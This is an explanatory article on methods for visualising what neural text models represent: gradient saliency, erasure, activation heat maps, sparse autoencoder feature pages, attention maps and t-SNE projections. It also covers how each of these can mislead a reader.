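# Visualising what neural text models represent: saliency maps, erasure tests and phrase-level displays

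## Text models, their internal vectors and the ways of displaying them

A neural text model is a computer program that turns text into an output, such as a label ("positive review"), a translation or the next word of a sentence. Between the text and the output, the program works only with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Training sets these numbers and no programmer gives them a meaning, so reading them tells a person almost nothing. Older language systems relied on features that people had defined, such as parts of speech. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, note that one could, at least in theory, look up how much weight such a system gave each feature.

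Researchers have built displays that make a text model's internal vectors, or their effects, visible. Some show the vectors' numbers as colours, while others highlight words in the input or give each phrase a score. Around 1990, Jeffrey Elman plotted the internal states of small networks he had trained on artificial sentences. Many current methods date from after 2013, when researchers tested them on classifiers that sort film reviews by sentiment.

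### From a sentence to a probability

In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (natural language processing), Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) used the sentence "I hate the movie." with networks that label sentences positive or negative. Each vector in these networks had 60 numbers.

The program first splits the text into tokens, the units a model reads. In this example, the tokens are the four words and the full stop, though many models also split rarer words into pieces. Each token is represented at the model's input by a vector called an embedding. Each embedding here has 60 numbers, so the five tokens have 300 in total. The network combines the embeddings into further vectors, called hidden states. "Representation" refers to both embeddings and hidden states, and an activation is the value of a single coordinate of one of these vectors on a given input.

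From the final hidden state h the model computes a class score, or logit, for each class: it multiplies h by a vector of weights belonging to that class and adds a constant. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

p(negative) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

where s₁ is the score for "negative" and s₂ the score for "positive". With scores of 2.5 and −2.5, to pick convenient numbers, the probability of "negative" is 0.993.

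Models differ mainly in how they get from embeddings to hidden states. A recurrent neural network (RNN) goes through the sentence one token at a time and updates a single hidden state:

hₜ = tanh(W·hₜ₋₁ + V·eₜ)

Here eₜ is the embedding of token t, W and V are matrices learned in training, and tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. In the example, the network reads "hate" at step two, and information about it has to last through three more updates before the classifier uses it. A bidirectional network adds a pass from right to left and joins the two results.

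The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with a separate memory cₜ and three gates. Each gate takes values between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current embedding and the previous hidden state. The input gate iₜ controls how much new material lₜ enters the memory, the forget gate fₜ how much of the old memory stays, and the output gate oₜ how much of the memory shows in the hidden state:

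cₜ = fₜ·cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·lₜ and hₜ = oₜ·tanh(cₜ)

When an LSTM's forget gate is near 1 and its input gate is near 0, the information stored in memory from "hate" stays almost unchanged as the network processes "the". Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) still has a chapter on recurrent networks and LSTMs, although most large models now use a different design.

That design is the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. It has no chain of updates. In each layer the model computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It compares each token's query with the keys of the others, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights. The token's new representation is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Any position can thus draw directly on any other, where a recurrent network may need two or more jumps, as *Introduction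 to Transformers* (2023) puts it. This holds for an encoder, but in a decoder, the type behind most text generators, a position draws only on itself and what precedes it. The restriction matters for displays because the decoder's vector for "good" in "good but far too long" contains nothing about the length.

### Which output to explain

An attribution is a number that measures how much an input word or phrase contributed to an output. The analyst has to choose that output before computing the attribution, and the choice can change the resulting display more than one might expect.

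With two classes, the probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. If deleting a word lowers the gap from 5 to 4, the probability falls from 0.993 to 0.982, a change that few colour scales would show. If deleting a word lowers the gap from 0.5 to −0.5, the probability falls from 0.62 to 0.38 and the label flips. The gap falls by one point in both cases, but a map based on probability will look pale where the model is confident and vivid where it is close to undecided.

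Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give a similar figure from work on generative models in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. (Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another and watching the output.) The choice of measure can also change where an effect appears to be. In experiments on the language model GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared how strongly two measures single out the last token of a sentence's subject. The ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for the difference between logits. With another way of corrupting the prompt, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

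With three or more classes, a further problem is that the probability of one class can change when only another class's score changes. Suppose the scores for positive, neutral and negative are 2, 1 and 0, which gives "positive" a probability of 0.67. If deleting a word lowers the neutral score to −1 and leaves the other scores unchanged, the probability of "positive" rises to 0.84. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used raw class scores for this reason when generating images typical of a class.

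Raw scores also have a weakness, because their zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every logit changes no probability, so a word that raises all the scores equally looks important but has no effect on the probabilities. Subtracting one score from another removes this problem. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this difference most when measures disagree, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes it as standard in activation patching. However, the difference can grow either because the right answer's score rose or because the wrong one's fell. An intervention that damages the model may cause the latter, so it is worth looking at the two scores separately. Probabilities remain useful for comparing models whose logits run on different scales, as *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) points out, and for seeing how an answer compares with everything else the model might have produced.

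One must also choose which label to explain. Simonyan and colleagues drew their maps for the class that the network ranked first, while Li and colleagues, in 2015, used the correct label, as assigned by human annotators. The two labels are the same when the model is right. When it is wrong, a map for the predicted label shows which parts of the input drove the error, and a map for the correct label shows which parts counted for or against the answer the model missed. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used the correct label to look for errors. In "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", which annotators had marked negative, "revelatory" received an importance of −0.90, meaning that the model did better without it. This is a good way to debug a classifier on test data, but it doesn't work on new text from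 a user, because nobody has labelled it.

The 2015 paper defines its measure on the class score but describes its sentiment maps as derivatives of the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. If that loss is the usual one, minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability, its derivatives shrink as the model becomes confident in that label, and the maps turn pale as described above. *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (Denil, Demiraj and colleagues, 2014) also uses the loss, but computes it as if the opposite of the network's prediction were true.

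An explanation can also show why a model gave one answer rather than another. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, did this for text classifiers, to find which label a part of the input is useful for, and against which alternative. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied the idea to next-word prediction, where the number of possible answers is enormous. For example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". The usual methods tend to highlight "from", which indicates little more than that a verb in "-ing" should follow. A contrastive explanation highlights "dog" when it compares "barking" with "crying", and "stop" when it compares "barking" with "walking". With only two classes, the gap between the scores is already a contrast. On a five-point sentiment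 scale, the analyst has to choose which labels to compare, and the words that separate "negative" from "very negative" are probably not those that separate it from "positive".

### The Stanford Sentiment Treebank

Many of the early experiments use data from *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013). The researchers ran 10,662 excerpts from film reviews through a parser, a program that divides sentences into nested grammatical phrases, and obtained 11,855 sentences and 215,154 phrases. Three people rated each phrase on a 25-position slider, viewing the phrases in random order so that the surrounding text would not influence them. Because the raters seldom used the extremes or stopped between the marked points, the researchers grouped the ratings into five classes, from very negative to very positive.

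The Treebank has human ratings for the parts of a text as well as the whole, so one can compare how a model and human readers judge a phrase such as "not good". A collection with one label per review can only show whether a model gets the whole review right. A second advantage is that Li and colleagues trained their 2015 models on every phrase in the parse trees, down to single words, so "not good" on its own is an ordinary input for those models. For a classifier trained only on full reviews, the fragment would be an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in its training data, and the classifier's score for it might mean very little.

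Socher and colleagues also used the data to test negation directly. They collected 21 positive sentences with their negations and counted how often a model's prediction changed from positive to negative. This happened in 19 per cent of cases for a classifier based on counts of words and word pairs, and in 71 per cent for their own network, which combines vectors along the parse tree. Negating a negative sentence can make it less negative without making it positive, as in "The movie was not terrible". A display that treats "not" as a switch from minus to plus would misrepresent such sentences.

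The models of the time had modest accuracy. The 2015 paper reports accuracies of 0.429 for the simple recurrent network, 0.469 for the LSTM and 0.488 for the bidirectional LSTM when classifying whole sentences into five classes. With only positive and negative classes, the accuracies are 0.850, 0.870 and 0.878 respectively. Even the best model misclassified more than half the sentences in the five-class task, which matters when judging a convincing map of one well-chosen sentence.

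### Four questions, and where the methods came from

Plots of activations in language research go back to Elman, but most of the other display methods came from computer vision. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Covering a dog's face made "pomeranian" much less likely, and when the face was hidden and a ball was visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". Simonyan and colleagues ranked pixels by how steeply the class score changes with each one, which they computed in a single backward pass through the network. Denil and colleagues applied this gradient method to film reviews in 2014. Two papers by Li with different co-authors, in 2015 and 2016, then made gradients and erasure into general tools for text.

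The transfer from images to text was not entirely smooth because text is discrete, as Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) stress in their review, *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*. A pixel can be made slightly darker, but a word such as "hate" can be changed slightly only as a vector. Text also has no obvious equivalent of the grey square used to cover part of an image.

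The methods differ in what they show about a model. Plotting activations, or placing many phrase vectors on a plane to see which lie close together, helps show what a vector contains. A model does not necessarily use everything its vectors contain, however. Belinkov and Glass cite a study of machine translation in which a classifier could read the tense from the model's sentence vectors about 90 per cent of the time, while only 79 per cent of the translations had the tense right. Gradients show what the output is sensitive to, and colouring each word or vector dimension by its gradient gives a saliency map. Erasing something and running the model again shows what changes when it is missing. Scoring whole phrases shows how words combine, once one isolates the interaction, the part of a phrase's effect that is not the sum of the effects of its parts. Two correct displays of the same sentence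 can disagree because they answer different questions.

### Faithful and plausible

A display can also look right without showing what it is meant to show. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that people often confuse: an explanation is plausible if it convinces a human reader, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. A map of "I hate the movie." that highlights "hate" is plausible because a person would have picked that word, but its appearance does not show whether the model relied on it.

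Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with an invented system whose heat map marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and make better decisions, even though every map misrepresents what the model used. A user study can therefore show that a display is helpful without showing that it is faithful. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgements of quality or human-provided labels. In court, a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a reoffending score may be the worst possible outcome if the judge takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

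They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so it will always be wrong for some input. In practice, users need to know how far they can rely on it for a given model and kind of text. The problem persists with newer models. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that large language models' explanations of their own answers lean towards plausibility rather than faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe the decision process directly and the substitute tests rest on different assumptions.

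### Two toy scorers

If the scorer is a formula small enough to read, one can see what it does and check a display against it. Two such formulas are enough to show most of the difficulties. In both, a word's variable is 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent. Fractions are allowed because some methods need the score at values between 0 and 1. The score s stands for the gap between "positive" and "negative".

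Scorer A handles the phrase "not good", with g for "good" and n for "not":

s = 2g − 0.5n − 3ng

Scorer B handles a review that contains both "great" and "wonderful", with a for the one and b for the other:

s = 2(a + b − ab)

| Words present | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| only the first variable's word ("good"; "great") | 2 | 2 |
| only the other word ("not"; "wonderful") | −0.5 | 2 |
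| both | −1.5 | 2 |

In scorer A, the separate effects of the two words add up to 1.5, but the phrase scores −1.5. The difference of −3 is the interaction, which cannot be attributed to either word alone. In scorer B, the two words of praise are redundant; once one is present, the second adds nothing to the score. Their separate effects add up to 4, but the review scores 2, so the interaction is −2.

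## Plotting activations, attention weights and phrase vectors

The most direct displays plot values the network already computes, such as hidden-state coordinates, attention weights, or the relative positions of phrase vectors. None of these values is an estimate of importance, although readers can easily mistake a strongly coloured cell for an important one.

### Heat maps of whole vectors

In their 2015 paper, Li and colleagues drew each phrase as a strip of 60 coloured bars, one for each coordinate of its vector. Comparing the strips of related phrases shows which coordinates change when a word is added. When "a lot", "so much" or "incredibly" strengthened a phrase, the values of a few coordinates grew. Li and colleagues acknowledged that the pattern for negation was less clear, but some coordinates consistently switched between blue and red.

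A second kind of heat map shows the LSTM's hidden state after each word of a sentence, with one column per word and one row per coordinate. Li and colleagues compared two sentences of opposite sentiment, both with two clauses joined by "though", and added a panel showing the absolute difference between them at each step. The difference stayed near zero in most coordinates, and it shrank when the LSTM read the final words, "interesting" and "boring". A network might use "though" to make the second clause agree with the first, or it might let the two clauses compete until the stronger one wins. Li and colleagues thought the shrinking difference favoured competition.

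These pictures are a good source of hypotheses but weak evidence for them. The researchers chose the handful of phrases shown and did not report how often a given coordinate reverses under negation, although the Treebank has enough phrases to measure this. They also included no control. Adding an irrelevant word would change some coordinates too, and readers would need to see that strip to know what is special about "not". With "though", the difference would probably also shrink in a network that ignored the word and added up the sentiment of the others. Replacing "though" with "and" would help to separate the two explanations.

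Another problem is that colour shows the size of an activation but not how the network uses it. In the final hidden state, a coordinate of 0.9 with a classifier weight of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the class score, whereas a coordinate of 0.2 with a weight of 3 adds 0.6, yet the first bar is much brighter. For the final state, one can plot these products instead. Earlier states have no such simple remedy, because they go through further updates before reaching the classifier.

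The layout of a heat map can also mislead. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, point out that a heat map emphasises the order of the coordinates, which the model doesn't use. A block of neighbouring red bars therefore reflects only how the coordinates happen to be numbered. They also consider colour a poor way to encode the values, and found that heat maps scale badly to longer vectors. Their tool plots each coordinate's value as a line along the sentence.

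### Text coloured by a single unit

A plot can also show a single unit over a long text, rather than all the units for one phrase. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character, some on *War and Peace* and others on the Linux kernel's source code. They picked one coordinate of the memory c, which they call a cell, and coloured each character by tanh(c), from red at −1 to blue at +1.

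Several cells had a readable pattern. One started high at the beginning of each line and decayed with every character until the next line break, so it tracked line length. Others switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments or in the brackets after an "if", and one grew stronger as the code was indented more deeply. The quotation cell tracked a passage of about 230 characters, even though the training procedure could not directly learn dependencies longer than 100 characters. The researchers suspect that such cells develop on shorter passages and then generalise to longer ones.

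A cell that tracks quotation marks is better evidence than a strip of 60 bars, because quotations have a definite beginning and end, so anyone can test the cell on text the researchers did not choose and count its errors. But the examples are selected, so they show that some cells are readable, not that most are. Strobelt and colleagues found that single units in text models rarely had a clear meaning, apart from a few for quotes, brackets and commas.

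LSTMVis works with groups of units. The user selects a stretch of text, such as "a little prince", and sets a threshold. The tool finds the units whose activations stay above the threshold throughout the stretch, and the user can also require them to be below it just before or after. It then searches the dataset for other stretches where many of the same units are on, ranks them by the size of the overlap, and shows the top 50 beside annotations such as parts of speech.

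In one test, Strobelt and colleagues used a language model with 650 units per layer, trained on newspaper text. When they selected the noun phrase "a very marked improvement", every match the tool displayed was another noun phrase. Selecting "has invited", the beginning of a verb phrase, returned verb phrases. These matches suggested that the model represents the two kinds of phrase differently. The researchers stress that the tool cannot confirm such a hypothesis, so they tested it by computing the set of active units for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated part of the data. When they plotted these sets, the two kinds of phrase fell largely into separate regions.

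### Feature pages from sparse autoencoders

Large language models have far too many units to inspect in this way, and the units are also hard to interpret because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations. If so, a concept is a pattern across many units and can't be seen by plotting any one of them.

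Sparse autoencoders are small networks that try to recover these directions. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer vector f, and a decoder rebuilds x from f. As *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) writes it, training minimises the average of

‖x − decoder(f)‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where f = encoder(x)

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second sums the absolute values in f, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how strongly. Each coordinate of f is a "feature", and ideally only a few are active on any token.

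A feature page displays one feature by listing the passages that activate it most, usually with the tokens coloured by activation. *DECODE* (2026) gives examples of one feature that is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and another that is active on misspellings such as "freind" and "recieve". The paper puts the usual number of features between 16,384 and 262,144, which is too many for people to read every page. A second language model reads the top passages and writes a label. To score the label, a model predicts the feature's activations from the label alone, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations (*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, 2026).

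### The interpretability illusion

With feature pages, as with many older displays of single units, the reader has to infer a concept from the examples with the highest activations. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that this inference can go badly wrong. They used BERT, a transformer encoder that Google released in 2018, to process 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. They represented each sentence by a vector of 768 numbers from the final layer, then sorted the sentences by the value of one coordinate, or neuron.

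The top sentences for neuron 221 differed in theme from one dataset to another, even though the model was the same. On the Quora questions, they were questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears, and these results alone would have suggested a neuron for song titles. On one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

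To see how general this was, the team annotated sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a random mixture of all the coordinates), or random sentences. Two people judged each set.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets annotated | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
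| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The random sentences show that the annotators were not seeing patterns everywhere. But random directions produced clear patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is no evidence that the neuron is special. The annotated neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections.

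Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in its representation space. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to come from the same neighbourhood and resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the far end of a direction falls in a different neighbourhood for each. Annotators' habits also contribute to the illusion. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another found 40 patterns in 25 directions.

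The study shows that some concepts do have a direction in BERT, but that ten top examples from one source are a poor way to find it. The researchers divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within a single collection, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, against 1.7 per cent expected by chance. The trend held in all four collections for 1.9 per cent of pairs, still far more than expected by chance.

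Sparse features are read in the same way and have the same weakness, even though training keeps each of them inactive on most text. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) recounts an experiment in which features from transformers with random weights received label scores similar to those of features from trained ones. The result for random directions in BERT was similar. A random network has learned nothing, so a tidy page of examples probably reflects regularities in the text itself. The paper adds that an accurate label can still fail to identify a feature, because it may fit many others equally well. *DECODE* describes a case in which two features split the vocabulary of mathematics arbitrarily, so the label "mathematics" would fit both.

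A feature page therefore needs the controls that the BERT study used: passages from several different kinds of text collection, and a comparison page made the same way for a random direction or a network with random weights. It should also show passages from the middle of the activation range, because a label that fits only the extremes describes a small part of what the feature responds to.

### Attention maps

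Attention weights are the most tempting numbers to plot, because they already look like a measure of importance. In a transformer, the weight that position i gives to position j is

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₙ exp(qᵢ·kₙ / √d)

where q and k are the query and key vectors, d is their length, and the sum runs over all the positions that i can draw on. The layer then uses these weights to add up the value vectors vⱼ. An attention map is a grid of these weights or, for a classifier with a single attention layer, the sentence with each word coloured by its weight.

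The debate over such maps began with classifiers of the second type. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied bidirectional LSTMs in which an attention layer takes a weighted average of the hidden states and passes it to the classifier. They argued that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the output.

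Ranking words by attention agreed only weakly with ranking them by gradients or by the effect of leaving out one word at a time. Agreement was measured with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the average was about 0.39 for gradients and 0.34 for leaving words out. On a task of telling posts about hockey from posts about baseball, the averages were 0.14 or lower. Replacing the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately raised agreement with gradients on the Treebank to 0.69.

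The contrast suggests that the likely cause is the way an LSTM's hidden states mix in information from neighbouring words. The hidden state at "movie" also contains information about "hate", so a high weight there, which the map shows by colouring "movie", need not mean that the word itself mattered.

Jain and Wallace tested whether the attention weights affected the output by shuffling them among the words 100 times for each text while keeping the hidden states fixed. The prediction often barely changed. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01, and found them for many texts. In one negative film review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 both times. One exception was a classifier that detected diabetes in hospital records. Its decisions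 depended on a few indicative words, and changing the attention to them changed the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the second set of experiments. A model learns the parameters that produce its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so weights that someone inserts by hand for one text do not belong to any model. Such weights are also easy to find, because a review in their data has 179 tokens on average and a two-class prediction is a single number, so a great many weightings will give the same result. In their view, attention can offer an explanation without being the only one.

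They first checked whether the models needed attention at all by training versions that gave every word the same weight. On two news tasks, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, by less than 0.01. Shuffling the attention weights on those tasks therefore proves little, because the models do almost as well with equal weights. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

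They then trained whole models to imitate the original's predictions while keeping their attention as different as possible. This worked, though the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found text by text. Finally, they tested whether different sets of weights were equally informative. They gave the weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context and has to classify the text from the weighted average. Its F1 scores were as follows:

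| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Treebank | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were more useful than those the simple network learned for itself, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. The imitator's weights were mostly much worse, except on anaemia. However, a word can be informative for the task even if this particular LSTM did not rely on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that anyone who wants a single faithful account of the model should hesitate to use attention, but they do not extend this caution to plausible accounts.

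### Attention in large language models

The argument has continued with transformers, which produce many attention maps instead of one. Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, has 16 layers with 32 attention heads each, so every text produces 512 maps. Many look alike because they highlight the same token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that in Llama and other widely used models the first token often receives the most attention in 98 per cent of heads, although it carries little information. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

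The formula shows how a token can have a high weight and little effect. What reaches the output is the weight multiplied by the value vector, and that vector may be short or may point against the others. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, propose plotting each token's share of the output instead:

cᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ · (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) · cos(oᵢ, vⱼ)

Here oᵢ is the output and vⱼ is the value vector after the layer's final projection. For example, suppose the vectors have only one coordinate. The first token has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.1, and the second has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 2. The output is 0.08 + 0.4 = 0.48, so the first token receives 80 per cent of the attention but supplies about 17 per cent of the output.

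Cunningham and Cirone tested the measure on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They set the value vectors of high-ranked or low-ranked tokens to zero and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. Raw attention was the least accurate at identifying important tokens, attention multiplied by the length of the value vector was better, and the full measure was best. The main comparison leaves the sinks in place because deleting them disrupts the models enough to distort the results. The measure covers only what a token adds to one layer's output, which later layers may discard.

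In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in four small language models, which raised the attention to these tokens by 16 to 24 per cent. Predictions did not improve overall. Two models showed no effect, one showed signs of harm, and in the fourth the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The result fits the view that the attention a token receives is a poor guide to its influence, but the intervention was mild. In one model, the average weight rose only from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and the researchers confirmed the increase only at short distances.

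Other work defends using attention to explain predictions. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against it are wrong, and isolate a component of the attention matrix that has a causal role in the prediction. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) presents a method that learns to combine the weights of different heads to predict the effect of removing parts of the input. It does about as well as methods that need much more computation.

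These results conflict less than the 2019 paper titles suggest. Attention weights contain information about influence, but extracting it requires a further step, such as including the value vectors or learning which heads to count. A map of raw weights, whether from one head or averaged over all of them, shows where a layer drew information from and should be labelled that way rather than as "importance".

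### How t-SNE draws a map of phrases

A third type of display shows many vectors at once. Each word or phrase becomes a dot on a plane, and dots that lie close together are supposed to have similar vectors. Reducing 60 or 768 coordinates to two loses information, and the method determines which information is lost. The most common choice is t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008. It is designed to preserve neighbourhoods and works in four steps.

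First, it turns distances into probabilities. For each point xᵢ it computes how likely every other point is to be its neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²), with k ≠ i

The width σᵢ determines how far the neighbourhood of point i reaches. The user sets it indirectly by choosing a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. The program then adjusts every σᵢ until the entropy of the probabilities around point i equals the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity. A point with 30 equally close neighbours and no others would have a perplexity of exactly 30. In a plot of only 50 phrases, a perplexity of 30 would mean that each point has more than half of the phrases as neighbours.

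Second, it makes the probabilities symmetric: pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of points. Third, it places the points on the plane, at positions yᵢ, and computes similar probabilities there with a function that falls off more slowly:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ,ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹, with k ≠ l

Finally, it moves the points by gradient descent to make the two sets of probabilities as similar as possible, which means minimising

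KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

There are many arrangements that no small movement improves, and the starting positions influence which of them the program reaches.

### "Not good" and "not bad"

Li and colleagues used t-SNE to see how their sentiment networks combine words. They plotted positive and negative words together with modified and negated phrases, and added some random words for comparison. "Not good" and "not nice" lay among the negative words, as expected, but "not bad" also lay closer to the negative words than to the positive ones. Linguists have long discussed this asymmetry. One explanation is that "good" is the neutral end of its scale, since people ask "how good is it?" without implying that it is good. Li and colleagues concluded that the network had not learned one fixed operation for "not".

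Whole clauses behaved similarly. Adding "although it had bad acting" or "but it is too long" to "I like the movie" moved the sentence towards the negative region, but adding a favourable clause to "I hate X" hardly moved that sentence.

The finding is believable, partly because in the Treebank's human ratings, too, negating a negative phrase may only make it less negative. The plot alone would be weak evidence, because the claim about "not bad" compares one phrase's distances from two separate groups, and t-SNE doesn't reliably preserve distances between groups.

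### Why the clusters may not be real

The formulas explain most of the distortions. Cluster sizes mean little because each point has its own width σᵢ, which is smaller in dense regions and larger in sparse ones, so a tight group and a loose group can come out the same size. The gaps between clusters also mean little. Each term of the objective is multiplied by pᵢⱼ, which is close to zero for distant pairs, so moving two unrelated clusters from five to ten centimetres apart hardly changes the objective.

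Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that even the presence of clusters can mislead. Their main argument starts from the first formula. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance between points multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same. For example, if two squared distances are 1 and 4, one point is twice as far away as the other. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes these two distances to 10.05 and 10.20, a difference of 1.5 per cent, but t-SNE treats the original and the new distances identically.

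Any clustered dataset therefore has an "impostor", a dataset whose points are all almost equally far apart but which produces exactly the same possible plots. Bergam and colleagues measure separation with the silhouette score, which compares each point's average distance to its own cluster with that to the nearest other cluster. The score is 1 for perfect separation and 0 for almost none. They prove that a plot with a score of 1 can come from data with any score between 0 and 1. The impostor keeps the order of the distances, so the nearest neighbour of "not good" is still the same phrase, but the plot cannot show how much nearer that phrase is than the rest.

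t-SNE can also hide clusters that exist in the data. The researchers drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them cleanly. They then added a single point at the centre of the data. It became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the clusters disappeared from the plot. With vectors for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, adding 220 such points halved the silhouette score of the plot. t-SNE also cannot show a genuine outlier as extremely remote, and often places it in a cluster.

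t-SNE is least stable when the distances between points are nearly equal, as they tend to be in spaces with many dimensions, so text vectors are at particular risk. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all the same distance apart, changed the squared distances by no more than about 1 per cent, and obtained strikingly different plots. UMAP, a popular alternative, was also unstable in this way and produced much the same plot for a real dataset and its impostor. However, earlier proofs show that t-SNE does display clusters that are well separated in the original data, and because it is unaffected by a constant added to all the distances, it may help to filter out noise.

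### Checking a projection

Running t-SNE with several random starts and perplexities is a sensible first check, and a pattern that appears in only one plot should be dropped. But this check does not detect exaggerated clusters, because the impostor datasets give the same plots as the real ones at every perplexity.

To tell whether a pattern in the plot is real, one has to check the original vectors. For "not bad", one would compute its average distance to the positive words and to the negative words in all 60 dimensions and print both numbers beside the plot. For clusters, one can report the silhouette score of the original vectors or draw the full table of distances as a grid. In experiments by Bergam and colleagues, such a grid clearly distinguished the real data from the impostor. In the BERT study, a UMAP plot suggested that the four text collections formed separate clusters, and Bolukbasi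 and colleagues confirmed this by training a linear classifier on the original vectors to tell the collections apart.

A second plot, drawn with principal component analysis (PCA), also helps. PCA projects the points onto the two directions along which they vary most, which can shrink distances but never stretch them. Points that are far apart in the plot are therefore at least that far apart in the original space, but points that overlap may differ in the directions left out.

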